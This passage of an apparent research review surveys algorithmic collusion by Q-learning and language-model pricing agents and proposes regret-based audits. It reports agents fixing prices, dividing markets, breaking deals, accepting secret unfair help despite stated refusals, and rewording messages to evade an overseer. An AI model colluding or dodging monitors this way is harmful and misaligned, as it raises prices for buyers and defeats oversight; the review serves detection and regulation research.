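Agents can also learn too little because they don't explore enough. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that use batteries to buy electricity, store it and sell it later. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could be the reason. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) developed the argument with a theoretical model of two Q-learners and further simulations. In those simulations, some of the more sophisticated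 algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones. If this holds generally, better algorithms should lower prices.

More exploration can evidently help agents to coordinate as well as to compete. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore and a slower learning rate, Δ rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. The 2026 replication kept training fixed at two million rounds as it made the price grids finer, so the agents had less experience of each state. The average price gain fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. A gain of 0.24 corresponds to a Δ of roughly 0.37, well below the 0.70 that Calvano and colleagues obtained with 100 prices and no fixed limit on training. The kind of exploration may be what matters, since occasional random prices rarely produce the sequence of cuts that an agent would need to try before discovering that the sequence is profitable.

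Agents that do not use Q-learning can also reach high prices. In *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied firms that first charge random prices, then estimate demand from that period and use the estimate to set prices. In the earlier example, two agents that left rivals out of their demand estimates settled at a price of 4. If their past prices had always moved together, each would have estimated that raising its price by 1 would lose it only one sale, and both would have settled at the monopoly price of 5. Baek and colleagues proved that symmetric exploration can lead to monopoly prices, and found high prices in simulations based on a real market for rented flats.

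### Speed and unfamiliar rivals

den Boer and colleagues also objected that Q-learning is too slow to be a practical threat. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed an average of 850,000 rounds. An agent that changed its price every hour would take 97 years, and one that changed it every minute would take about 19 months.

The objection is stronger if one judges the agents by the objective in their code. With a δ of 0.95, profits after the first 100 rounds carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, and the agents choose almost entirely at random during those first 100 rounds. They reach high prices long afterwards, when profits barely count towards their objective. den Boer and colleagues argue that researchers should assess an algorithm by its full stream of discounted profits, and report that a simple alternative can outperform Q-learning. A real firm might still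 be willing to wait, since it may discount future profits less than its program does.

Firms could also train agents in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training transfers by giving trained agents new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The 2026 replication stopped learning before switching partners, so the agents could not adapt. Their price gain fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which also corresponds to a Δ of roughly 0.2. The agents had therefore learned to coordinate with a particular partner, so a regulator that tested an agent without that partner might see little sign of coordination.

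The replication describes work by Eschenbaum and colleagues, who also found that coordination broke down between agents that had not trained together, but that it survived when each agent could see only its own last price. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar ones, and found that agents colluded much sooner. The objection that learning is too slow therefore applies more to the basic table than to learning agents in general.

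As for realism, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms learned by themselves. Those algorithms do not necessarily use Q-learning, and Klein considers it unlikely that any real pricing system relies on Q-learning alone.

### Conduct estimates on simulated data

No study appears to have tried the econometric methods on learning agents whose rules are known, either by estimating θ with costs hidden or by applying a Rivers–Vuong test to the agents' prices.

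In the closest work, *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) simulated two Q-learners that set quantities and a third that acted as a competition authority. Without the authority, the sellers produced 18 per cent less than in Cournot's model when their costs were fixed. With linear demand, this implies a θ of 1.5/0.82 − 1, or 0.83. The authority learned to investigate whenever both sellers produced less than the Cournot quantity, and output rose to the Cournot level. But its reward rule already defined collusion as output below that level, so the authority did not have to infer conduct from data with unknown costs.

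*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes a test that retrains one agent while the other's strategy stays fixed. If the agents have been colluding, the retrained agent learns to exploit the other. The paper also offers a version that needs only observational data from one algorithm. The test suits the kind of coordination found in the 2026 replication, where a better strategy existed but neither agent had found it. If effective threats had made the high price a true equilibrium, the retrained agent would have found nothing to exploit, so the test could miss the behaviour that economists define as collusion.

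The published simulations suggest that econometric methods could mistake coordination for competition. At the replication's average price of 1.775, one-round price competition implies a marginal cost of 1.35 and joint profit maximisation implies 0.30. The true cost is 1, so the competitive model comes closer, even though the agents have captured 86 per cent of the extra profit from coordinating. A formal test might give a different result because it would be based on how implied costs vary with the instruments, not on their level.

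Conduct would be even harder to estimate from Calvano and colleagues' experiments with random demand. Their agents chose prices before they could observe the change in demand, and the changes did not persist. An outsider would therefore estimate a θ near zero, as with a price that never moves, even though Δ was 0.70 to 0.80. A fairer trial would hold demand at each new level until the agents had finished adapting, and only then record the price and quantity.

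## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents usually reach high prices within a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learners need hundreds of thousands. The language-model agents need no training in the market because the text they learned from already covers pricing and competition. They also write down reasons for each price, which researchers can study alongside the prices. Most of these experiments use Calvano and colleagues' logit market, so their results can be converted to one scale even when the papers report different measures.

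### Two prompts for the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran pairs of agents built on GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its marginal cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand function and could not send messages. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit.

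Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the opening instructions. The profit-focused version ended with a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged the agent to take risks to gather data, and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs of each, both versions produced prices above the Nash price of 1.47. The profit-focused version produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93, and profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit-focused version, they also answered that lower prices sell more, so the remark about undercutting added no new information.

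The table shows three later or comparable results on the scales used earlier. Profit is per seller, in units where Nash profit is 22.29 and monopoly profit is 33.75.

| Model and instructions | Runs | Average price | Average profit | Price gain | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting version | 21 | 1.689 | 28.6 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, same but told to prefer earlier profit | 12 | 1.685 | 28.3 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
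| GPT-5.2, profit-focused version | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.2, released two years after the first experiments, has the highest price gain in the table and the lowest Δ. If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, Δ would have been 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied widely between runs or between sellers, and the average describes few of the runs well.

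### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit-focused instructions wrote about 60 per cent of these.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, which might change prices by itself, but this cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. An agent's writing can evidently influence its prices. However, because the researchers added a fear instead of removing one, the experiment does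 not show how much of the original price rise came from fear.

Fish and colleagues also measured how agents responded to each other's ordinary price changes. With the profit-focused instructions, an agent cut its price by about 0.010 after its rival cut by 0.10, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next round. With the undercutting instructions, it cut by only 0.002 in response to its rival. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

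The average response looks too weak to deter undercutting. If both agents charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, it gains 2.8 in that round, in the table's units, and loses about 1.1 over all later rounds from its rival's response. The agents may react more strongly to large cuts than to ordinary fluctuations, which the regression would not reveal. They may also fear a price war that would not actually happen. That would still be tacit collusion, but if one agent were forced to cut its price, its rival would not punish it.

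### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before answering. They ran each condition ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run. Each agent's prompt stated how much to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 consecutive rounds.

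They report every result as a percentage above 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price in this market is 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The table gives recalculated results, assuming that all sellers in a condition charge the reported price.

| Sellers | Price | Reported rise | Rise over own Nash price | Price gain | Δ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
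| Two, one patient and one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Two, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Three, patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four, patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Five, patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The five agents captured about as much of the available extra profit as the pair with unequal data, although their reported price rise was 3 per cent and the pair's was 7 per cent. They were therefore not almost competitive, as the 3 per cent rise suggests. That figure is also based on the lowest price in the final round, not an average, so it understates what buyers typically paid.

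Even with the corrected Nash price, percentage price rises can't be used to rank coordination, because the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices grows with the number of sellers. The monopoly price is 31 per cent above the Nash price for two sellers and 60 per cent above it for five, so two sellers could not raise prices by 36 per cent without charging more than a monopolist. The Nash value of θ, by contrast, falls from 0.11 with two sellers to 0.02 with five, so the five agents' low θ partly reflects their number.

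The three-agent result may look like perfect coordination only because the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, a round number that agents might choose anyway. The patient pairs settled at 1.80, the price a seller with one product and no rival would charge in this market. Neither price shows that the agents worked out how to maximise joint profit.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed to emerge with five agents, because prices never met the 5 per cent rule. But that rule measures how closely sellers agree on a price, not how high the price is, and the myopic pairs met it at the Nash price. It is also harder to meet with more sellers, since a single outlier breaks it. A fairer reading is that the five agents did not settle on a common price but kept prices well above the competitive level.

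### Checks against one-round benchmarks

Before these experiments, Keppo and colleagues checked that the model could solve simple pricing problems. They gave it the demand formula and asked it to set a price for a single round, repeating each problem 50 times. When it acted as each of two competing sellers, it came within 5 per cent of the Nash price in 46 trials for one seller and 42 for the other. When it acted as a monopolist with two products, it came within 5 per cent of the best price in 48 trials.

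The Nash test is much weaker than it sounds, because a model would have passed whether it charged only its marginal cost or colluded perfectly. At the demand settings used, marginal cost is 3.00, the Nash price is 3.12 and the joint monopoly price is 3.15. In another check, a monopolist that did not know the demand function learned over 300 rounds to charge 1.82, which is within about 1 per cent of the best price. This shows that the model can learn from sales data, but not that it competes when it has a rival.

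The myopic pairs provide better evidence. Without seeing the demand function, they settled at an average price of 1.472, almost exactly the Nash price, so the same model could compete when instructed to give the future no weight. Fish and colleagues tried milder wording that told agents to prefer earlier profit, but it barely changed GPT-4's prices.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini failed the same check. Keppo and colleagues ran it five times per condition, and its pairs of myopic sellers priced close to marginal cost, where either seller could have earned more by raising its price.

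| GPT-5-mini pair | Price | Price gain | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Unequal data | 2.09 | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | −0.94 | −1.75 |

Keppo and colleagues say that differences between agents weaken collusion here too, and prices do fall. But profits rise, because the patient pair had priced so far above the monopoly level that it lost most of its customers. With unequal patience, the GPT-5-mini pair moved from a price that hurt both buyers and sellers to one that was nearly ideal for the sellers.

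An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient GPT-5-mini pair's price from 2.31 to 1.04. That is well below the Nash price and leaves the sellers almost no profit, so firms would have little reason to use the instruction. It may also fail in other settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models, including GPT-5 Mini, acted as sellers and chose quantities. In that experiment, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

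### The model and its setup

The number of sellers may matter less than the choice of model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* put four sellers in the logit market for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each combination of models. It used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The average Δ was 0.79 when all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.24 when they all used DeepSeek's model. In the markets described earlier, it was 0.72 for Gemini and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano.

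Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Markets that included Claude, which followed its rivals' price cuts, were less collusive. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling. These results suggest that the effect of diversity depends on which models are in the market, and they cast some doubt on Keppo and colleagues' suggestion that regulators encourage diversity.

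The seller that raises the price tends not to profit most. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less, and it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired agents given their two different prompts, with the profit-focused agent charging more and earning less. An evaluator who looks for the agent that profits most may therefore miss the one that keeps the price up.

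Opening prices cannot explain all of the collusion in these experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports collusion over 300 rounds among agents built on a small DeepSeek model, even though the agents were given first-round prices within 0.05 of the Nash price.

How a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied price competition between sellers of identical products in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that named a price each round after reading the full price history kept prices high when competing with each other. When agents instead read a summary of their own profits and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. The setups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference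 changed the prices. Still, testing the model alone, without the software around it, could give the wrong answer. Bichler and colleagues' index is zero when price equals marginal cost, so even competitive prices can score slightly above zero on their price grid.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also coordinate by dividing products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents choose quantities of two products for 50 rounds. Inverse demand for each product was P = 100 − Q/2. One agent had a marginal cost of 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and the other agent had the reverse. Lin and colleagues tested six models, always pairing copies of the same one.

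In a run presented as typical of GPT-4.1, each agent became the only seller of its cheaper product. Buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, fell to 73 per cent of its Cournot level. If output of the two products is equal, this implies a price of about 68.8, compared with 63.3 under Cournot and 70 under monopoly. Δ is 0.99 and θ is 0.92, so the usual indices detect this case easily.

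θ and Δ can miss a market division that leaves total output unchanged. Suppose both agents have a cost of 50 per unit for both products. As Cournot competitors, each sells 33.3 units of each product at a price of 66.7. If each instead sells 66.7 units of one product and none of the other, prices, total output and joint profit stay the same, so θ is still 0.5 and Δ is still 0. Yet either agent could raise its profit from 1,111 to 1,250 in a single round by selling 16.7 units in its rival's market. An evaluator can detect this restraint only from each agent's output of each product.

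This possibility is realistic, since Lin and colleagues found that many models divided the markets but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. They measured division with the Herfindahl index, which runs from 0.5 for two equal sellers to 1 for a single seller. A value of 1 does not prove collusion, because the lower-cost agent would also have won all of each market if the agents had competed on price.

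The prompt may have encouraged the result, since it included advice that producing none of a product could be justified, especially when its cost was high. It also included a recommendation to experiment with changes of 15 to 20 units, about the amount that would have been most profitable for an agent re-entering a market it had abandoned. Lin and colleagues interpret the absence of such re-entry as a sign that agents expected retaliation, but agents that kept following a plan that worked would also have stayed out.

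### Ratings of messages and reasoning

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates one with five sellers and five buyers over 30 rounds. Each lot costs a seller 80 and is worth 100 to a buyer. The study measures prices and profits, and uses another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to read each seller's reasoning and rate the seller's coordination from 1 to 4.

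The table shows some of the outcomes for GPT-4.1 sellers. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible trades took place.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages allowed | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
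| Messages and pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |

When sellers could send messages, their coordination ratings and asking prices rose, but their estimated profit fell by about a quarter because they sold less. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for profit overlap, so the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that coordination raised profit. Without messages, the ratings still showed some cooperation, although asking prices were not above Agrawal and colleagues' competitive benchmark after the first ten rounds.

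That benchmark is debatable. Agrawal and colleagues call 90 the competitive price because it is midway between cost and value. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, every lot would sell at any price from 80 to 100. A price of 96 gives the sellers most of the gains from trade but does not by itself show a departure from competition.

Prices and ratings can also be misleading when they agree. In the CEO condition, a message threatened to shut down any seller that did not keep its margins healthy. Prices and ratings were very high from the start. But the threat gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers might have done so without coordinating.

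To test the rater, they had it score 500 rounds ten times each. The scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 means complete agreement. This shows that the rater is consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a rater that wrongly counted every mention of patience as coordination could have an equally high alpha.

Monitoring can also change what agents write. The overseer in this experiment scored sellers' messages and limited them to five characters after it detected strong collusion. Some sellers then sent arrows or the word "wait". In another session, a seller planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

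Models also rank differently on conduct ratings than on prices. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* scored the illegality of agents' conduct from transcripts. The share of games scoring 7 or more was 75 per cent for Grok 4, 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In the four-seller pricing experiment, Claude had the highest Δ and DeepSeek a much lower one. The models and games differ, so the two rankings don't contradict each other, but a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

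Most evidence on the larger models of 2026 comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. Converting these counts to Δ requires the Nash and monopoly profits in each market.

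Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three newer models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An observer with only the emails would conclude that the models had fixed prices, but one with only GPT-5.6 Sol's sales would see it undercutting its rivals.

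### Measuring outcomes alone

Keppo and colleagues argue that evaluators should rely on prices, because high prices harm buyers whatever causes them, and neither researchers nor the firms that use language models can see how a model reaches its decisions. They add that authorities also judge human sellers by their conduct, without knowing what executives are thinking.

Other results also show that a model's stated refusal is weak evidence about what it will do in a market. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would help form a cartel, and it said no. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models secret help in competitive games. Only two models always refused when the help was described as unfair, and both often accepted the same help when the wording was neutral.

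Still, an evaluator who ignores the text loses information useful for choosing a remedy. An agent that charges 2.00 because it defaults to round numbers may need a different pricing routine, while one that charges 2.00 to avoid retaliation may respond to a change in its instructions. Messages may also be legal evidence of an agreement. And a failed attempt to fix prices, though it doesn't show up in the average price, may be a sign that the same agents would fix prices with a more reliable partner.

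Outcome measures also require judgement. Keppo and colleagues' choice of Nash price made five agents look almost competitive, and the patient GPT-5-mini pair looks extremely collusive by price but barely collusive by profit. Prices are still the better evidence of harm to buyers, provided the evaluator uses the right benchmark for each market.

Researchers trying to explain those prices can best use the agents' text as a source of hypotheses to test. Fish and colleagues did this by changing an agent's plans and measuring the effect on its price. Agrawal and colleagues could have done the same by removing the passages their rater marked as coordination and checking whether the sellers then asked for lower prices.

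## Audits that examine decisions instead of prices

An auditor can avoid choosing a floor and a ceiling by checking whether each agent did the best it could given its rivals' actual choices. In the example market, two quantity-setting agents that produce 27 units each, at a price of 46, could each earn 20.25 more per round by producing more while the other stayed at 27. This missed profit is the agent's regret, and it is zero for Cournot competitors.

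### Two kinds of regret

External regret is the extra profit per round that an agent would have earned by taking the best single action in every round, with its rivals' actions unchanged. Calibrated regret, or swap regret, is the extra profit per round that the agent would have earned by replacing each action it used with whichever action would have done best in the rounds where it used that action, again with its rivals' actions unchanged.

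Suppose demand in the example market alternates between a slump (P = 40 − Q) and a boom (P = 100 − Q). Both agents can tell which is coming, and they collude perfectly. The table shows what one agent would earn under different rules if the other kept to the collusive output.

| One agent's rule | Output in slump | Output in boom | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collude | 7.5 | 22.5 | 562.50 |
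| Best single output | 22.5 | 22.5 | 506.25 |
| Best replacement for each output | 11.25 | 33.75 | 632.81 |

The agent's external regret is −56.25, because its output follows demand and a fixed output would not. An auditor who tested only external regret would therefore pass a perfect cartel. The agent's calibrated regret is 70.31, which reveals the cartel.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, make the same point with a seller that can recognise buyers who won't pay much, and they base their audit on calibrated regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that external regret is inadequate even when nobody has private information. In their example, one seller steers a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers profit,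 and both sellers' external regret shrinks towards zero.

Requiring low calibrated regret is feasible because some algorithms drive it to zero over time whatever their rivals do, as *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains. If every seller uses such an algorithm, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which sellers' prices may move together but no seller could gain by switching to a different price whenever its algorithm picks a particular one.

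### Testing a seller's own records

Hartline and colleagues' audit requires three records for each round: the price the seller charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices, the source code or a model of demand.

The probabilities allow the auditor to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given round. Suppose one agent in the example market always charges 46, and the second charges 46 with 90 per cent probability and 45 with 10 per cent probability. When the second agent charges 45, it takes the whole market and sells 55 units. The auditor divides those sales by the 10 per cent probability, which gives 550, and enters zero for rounds at 46. Over many rounds, the average approaches 55, the agent's actual sales at 45. Charging 45 instead of 46 would have raised the second agent's profit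 from 972 to 1,925, so its regret is large.

The 2024 version required the algorithm to give every price some probability in every round. A firm could do this by occasionally picking a price at random, at a small cost in profit. The 2025 version drops the requirement. If the algorithm would never have charged a given price in a round, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the algorithm might have charged. This is the most the seller could have sold if demand falls as price rises. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible demand. These assumptions give the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with its records.

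Gaps in the records therefore count against the seller. An agent that always charges the same price will usually fail, however competitive that price is, because its records can't show that it would have sold less at a higher price. This could be a problem for language models that settle on a round number. Language models also don't normally output a probability for each price, although Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the probabilities from the prices if the probabilities change slowly.

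The auditor chooses a regret limit, r, and an error rate, α, and adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r. With enough data, a seller whose pessimistic regret is at most r passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

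T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price, and π is the smallest probability of any price in use.

With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 1 per cent, a regret limit of 0.05 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 6.8 billion rounds, which would take an agent that repriced every second more than 200 years. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the large data requirement and suggest the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions.

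### When the auditor does not know costs

Regret depends on marginal cost, which the auditor may know only within a range. The audit uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the lowest regret. For the agents producing 27 units each, regret is lowest at a cost of 19, because producing 27 units is then each agent's best reply to the other's 27. If the auditor's range includes 19, both agents pass even though their true cost is 10.

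Hartline and colleagues found that this can happen without any deception. They simulated a million rounds between two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The agents usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. At its true cost of 0.1, the first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003, and the agent would have passed.

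These comparisons leave out the margin for sampling error. By the paper's formula, that margin would be about 150 in this simulation at 95 per cent confidence, although no seller could earn more than 1 per round. The formal test would therefore have failed any seller with these records, competitive or not. The estimates were informative, but their statistical guarantee was of no practical use.

Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating a seller's costs separately to narrow the range. They also suggest requiring companies that supply pricing algorithms to log the cost each client enters.

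In procurement auctions, where firms bid for contracts and the lowest bid wins, an authority can sometimes rule out competitive bidding without knowing the firms' costs. *Robust screens for noncompetitive bidding in procurement auctions* (Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2022) develops screens that do this. Suppose a firm wins 20 contracts out of 100, always with a bid of 100, and no rival ever bids between 100 and 102. If the firm had bid 1 per cent more each time, it would have won the same contracts for more money, whatever its costs. A competitive bidder should not miss that opportunity repeatedly.

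The screens also consider what would have happened if a firm had bid less. If cutting every bid by 1 per cent would have doubled the number of contracts it won, its bids make sense only if each contract cost it at least 98 per cent of what it bid. Such comparisons limit the share of observed bids that competition can explain. Hartline and colleagues point out that the screens allow costs to change from one auction to the next, whereas their own audit does not. But the authority needs every firm's bids to use the screens, which consider only deviations that change all of a firm's bids by the same proportion.

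### What passing and failing mean

A seller that passes the regret audit is "plausibly non-collusive," meaning that its prices were close to the best available for some cost in the range, given the information that can be inferred from those prices. It may still have colluded by acting as though its costs were higher, or by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

A seller that fails the audit may have coordinated with rivals, learned badly or kept inadequate records. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think a firm has little excuse for using a bad algorithm when good ones are readily available. The result applies to one run, not to the algorithm in general, so a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude should pass if the toss leads it to compete.

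Regret also doesn't account for how rivals would have reacted. At the average price of 1.775 that Q-learners reached in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an agent could have earned about 10 per cent more in a single round by charging 1.60. It would have high regret whether it was avoiding retaliation or had not discovered the better price. The audit therefore detects the high price in both cases, but it can't settle the dispute over whether threats sustain that price. Researchers investigate that question with forced deviations.

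*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines the algorithms' strategies directly. The auditor queries a copy of each algorithm with learning turned off, and maps which prices follow each state, meaning each combination of past prices. The auditor then looks for signs of reward and punishment in features of this map, such as how many states lead directly to the agents' resting point and how often a single state lies on the routes between others. These two features correlated strongly with Δ among Q-learners. But a correlation with profit doesn't establish that the agents were punishing each other, and even random Q-tables often lead back to one resting point.

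Some regulators have proposed banning algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a ban on all such exchange, including what algorithms learn from the market itself, conflicts with good learning. In some games, an agent that keeps its calibrated regret low against a gradually adjusting opponent must earn more than any fixed action would have. Its choices therefore reflect useful information about its opponent, even though the two never communicated. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets, but it means that related prices don't prove that algorithms communicated secretly.

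### High prices without threats

Prices become competitive if both sellers in a market keep their calibrated regret low. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that one such seller is not enough. In its main model, two sellers with no costs serve a buyer who will pay up to 1. They choose from at least 20 evenly spaced prices, and the lower price wins the sale. Each seller can see the probability its rival gave to each price. With 100 prices, the one-round Nash price is at most 0.02.

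One seller uses any algorithm whose external regret shrinks to zero. The other uses any strategy that earns it at least as much as picking prices at random. The average price and both sellers' profits are then provably at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly level, however close together the possible prices are. The proven fraction is tiny, with the second seller guaranteed only about 1 per cent of monopoly revenue. But when the researchers calculated the best fixed set of price probabilities for that seller, the average price was about 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

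The second seller charges 1 about 37 per cent of the time. Otherwise it spreads its prices between about 0.37 and 1, in proportions that give the learner the same expected profit at any price in that range. A slight adjustment then makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner makes the sale whenever the second seller charges 1. The second seller makes the sale in the other 63 per cent of rounds, at an average price of about 0.58, so each seller earns about 0.37 per round.

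The second seller never responds to anything the learner does, so it can't be threatening to punish the learner. If the learner also keeps its calibrated regret low, neither seller can gain much by switching to any other algorithm. This is a problem for the usual definition of collusion, because its supporters attribute high prices without threats to a failure to optimise. The researchers suggest that the definition may need to be broader.

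Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome, though not competitive, is not collusion, because collusion takes at least two sellers. The learner does what any good algorithm would do in a market with stable demand, and only the other seller departs from competitive play. Because the learner charges almost 1, the other seller could earn close to 1 by always charging slightly less. Its regret is therefore about 0.6, so it would fail the audit, while the learner would pass.

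The disagreement is about which alternatives a seller should consider. If the second seller undercut the learner in every round, the learner would lower its price too, and the extra profit would disappear. The second seller's algorithm is therefore a good choice, even though its prices are not when each round is judged separately. Hartline wants regulators to judge the prices, but concedes that they may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that sets prices naively.

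### Algorithms that react faster than rivals

Differences in speed can also raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that prices are higher in a competitive equilibrium when one seller's algorithm can react faster than its rivals. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) attributes such effects to commitment. The algorithm responds to rivals' current prices, but its owner cannot update it often, so rivals can count on its responses.

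In the earlier market, two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 3.33. Suppose instead that one seller's algorithm instantly sets the best reply to the other's price, and the slower seller knows this. When the slower seller raises its price by 1, the algorithm raises its own by 0.25, so the slower seller loses fewer customers than it would if the algorithm's price stayed fixed. The slower seller therefore charges 3.57 and the algorithm charges 3.39. They earn 22.3 and 23.0 respectively, compared with 22.2 each when they choose simultaneously.

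The two sellers have a Δ of 0.16, although each pursues only its own profit. The algorithm has no regret, and the slower seller's regret is about 0.1, or less than half a per cent of its profit, so both would probably pass a regret audit. If the algorithm instead matches its rival's price, the slower seller does best by charging the monopoly price of 5. Each seller could then have earned 28.1 instead of 25 by charging 3.75 while the other stayed at 5, so both would fail a reasonably strict audit.

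### Choosing an algorithm as a game

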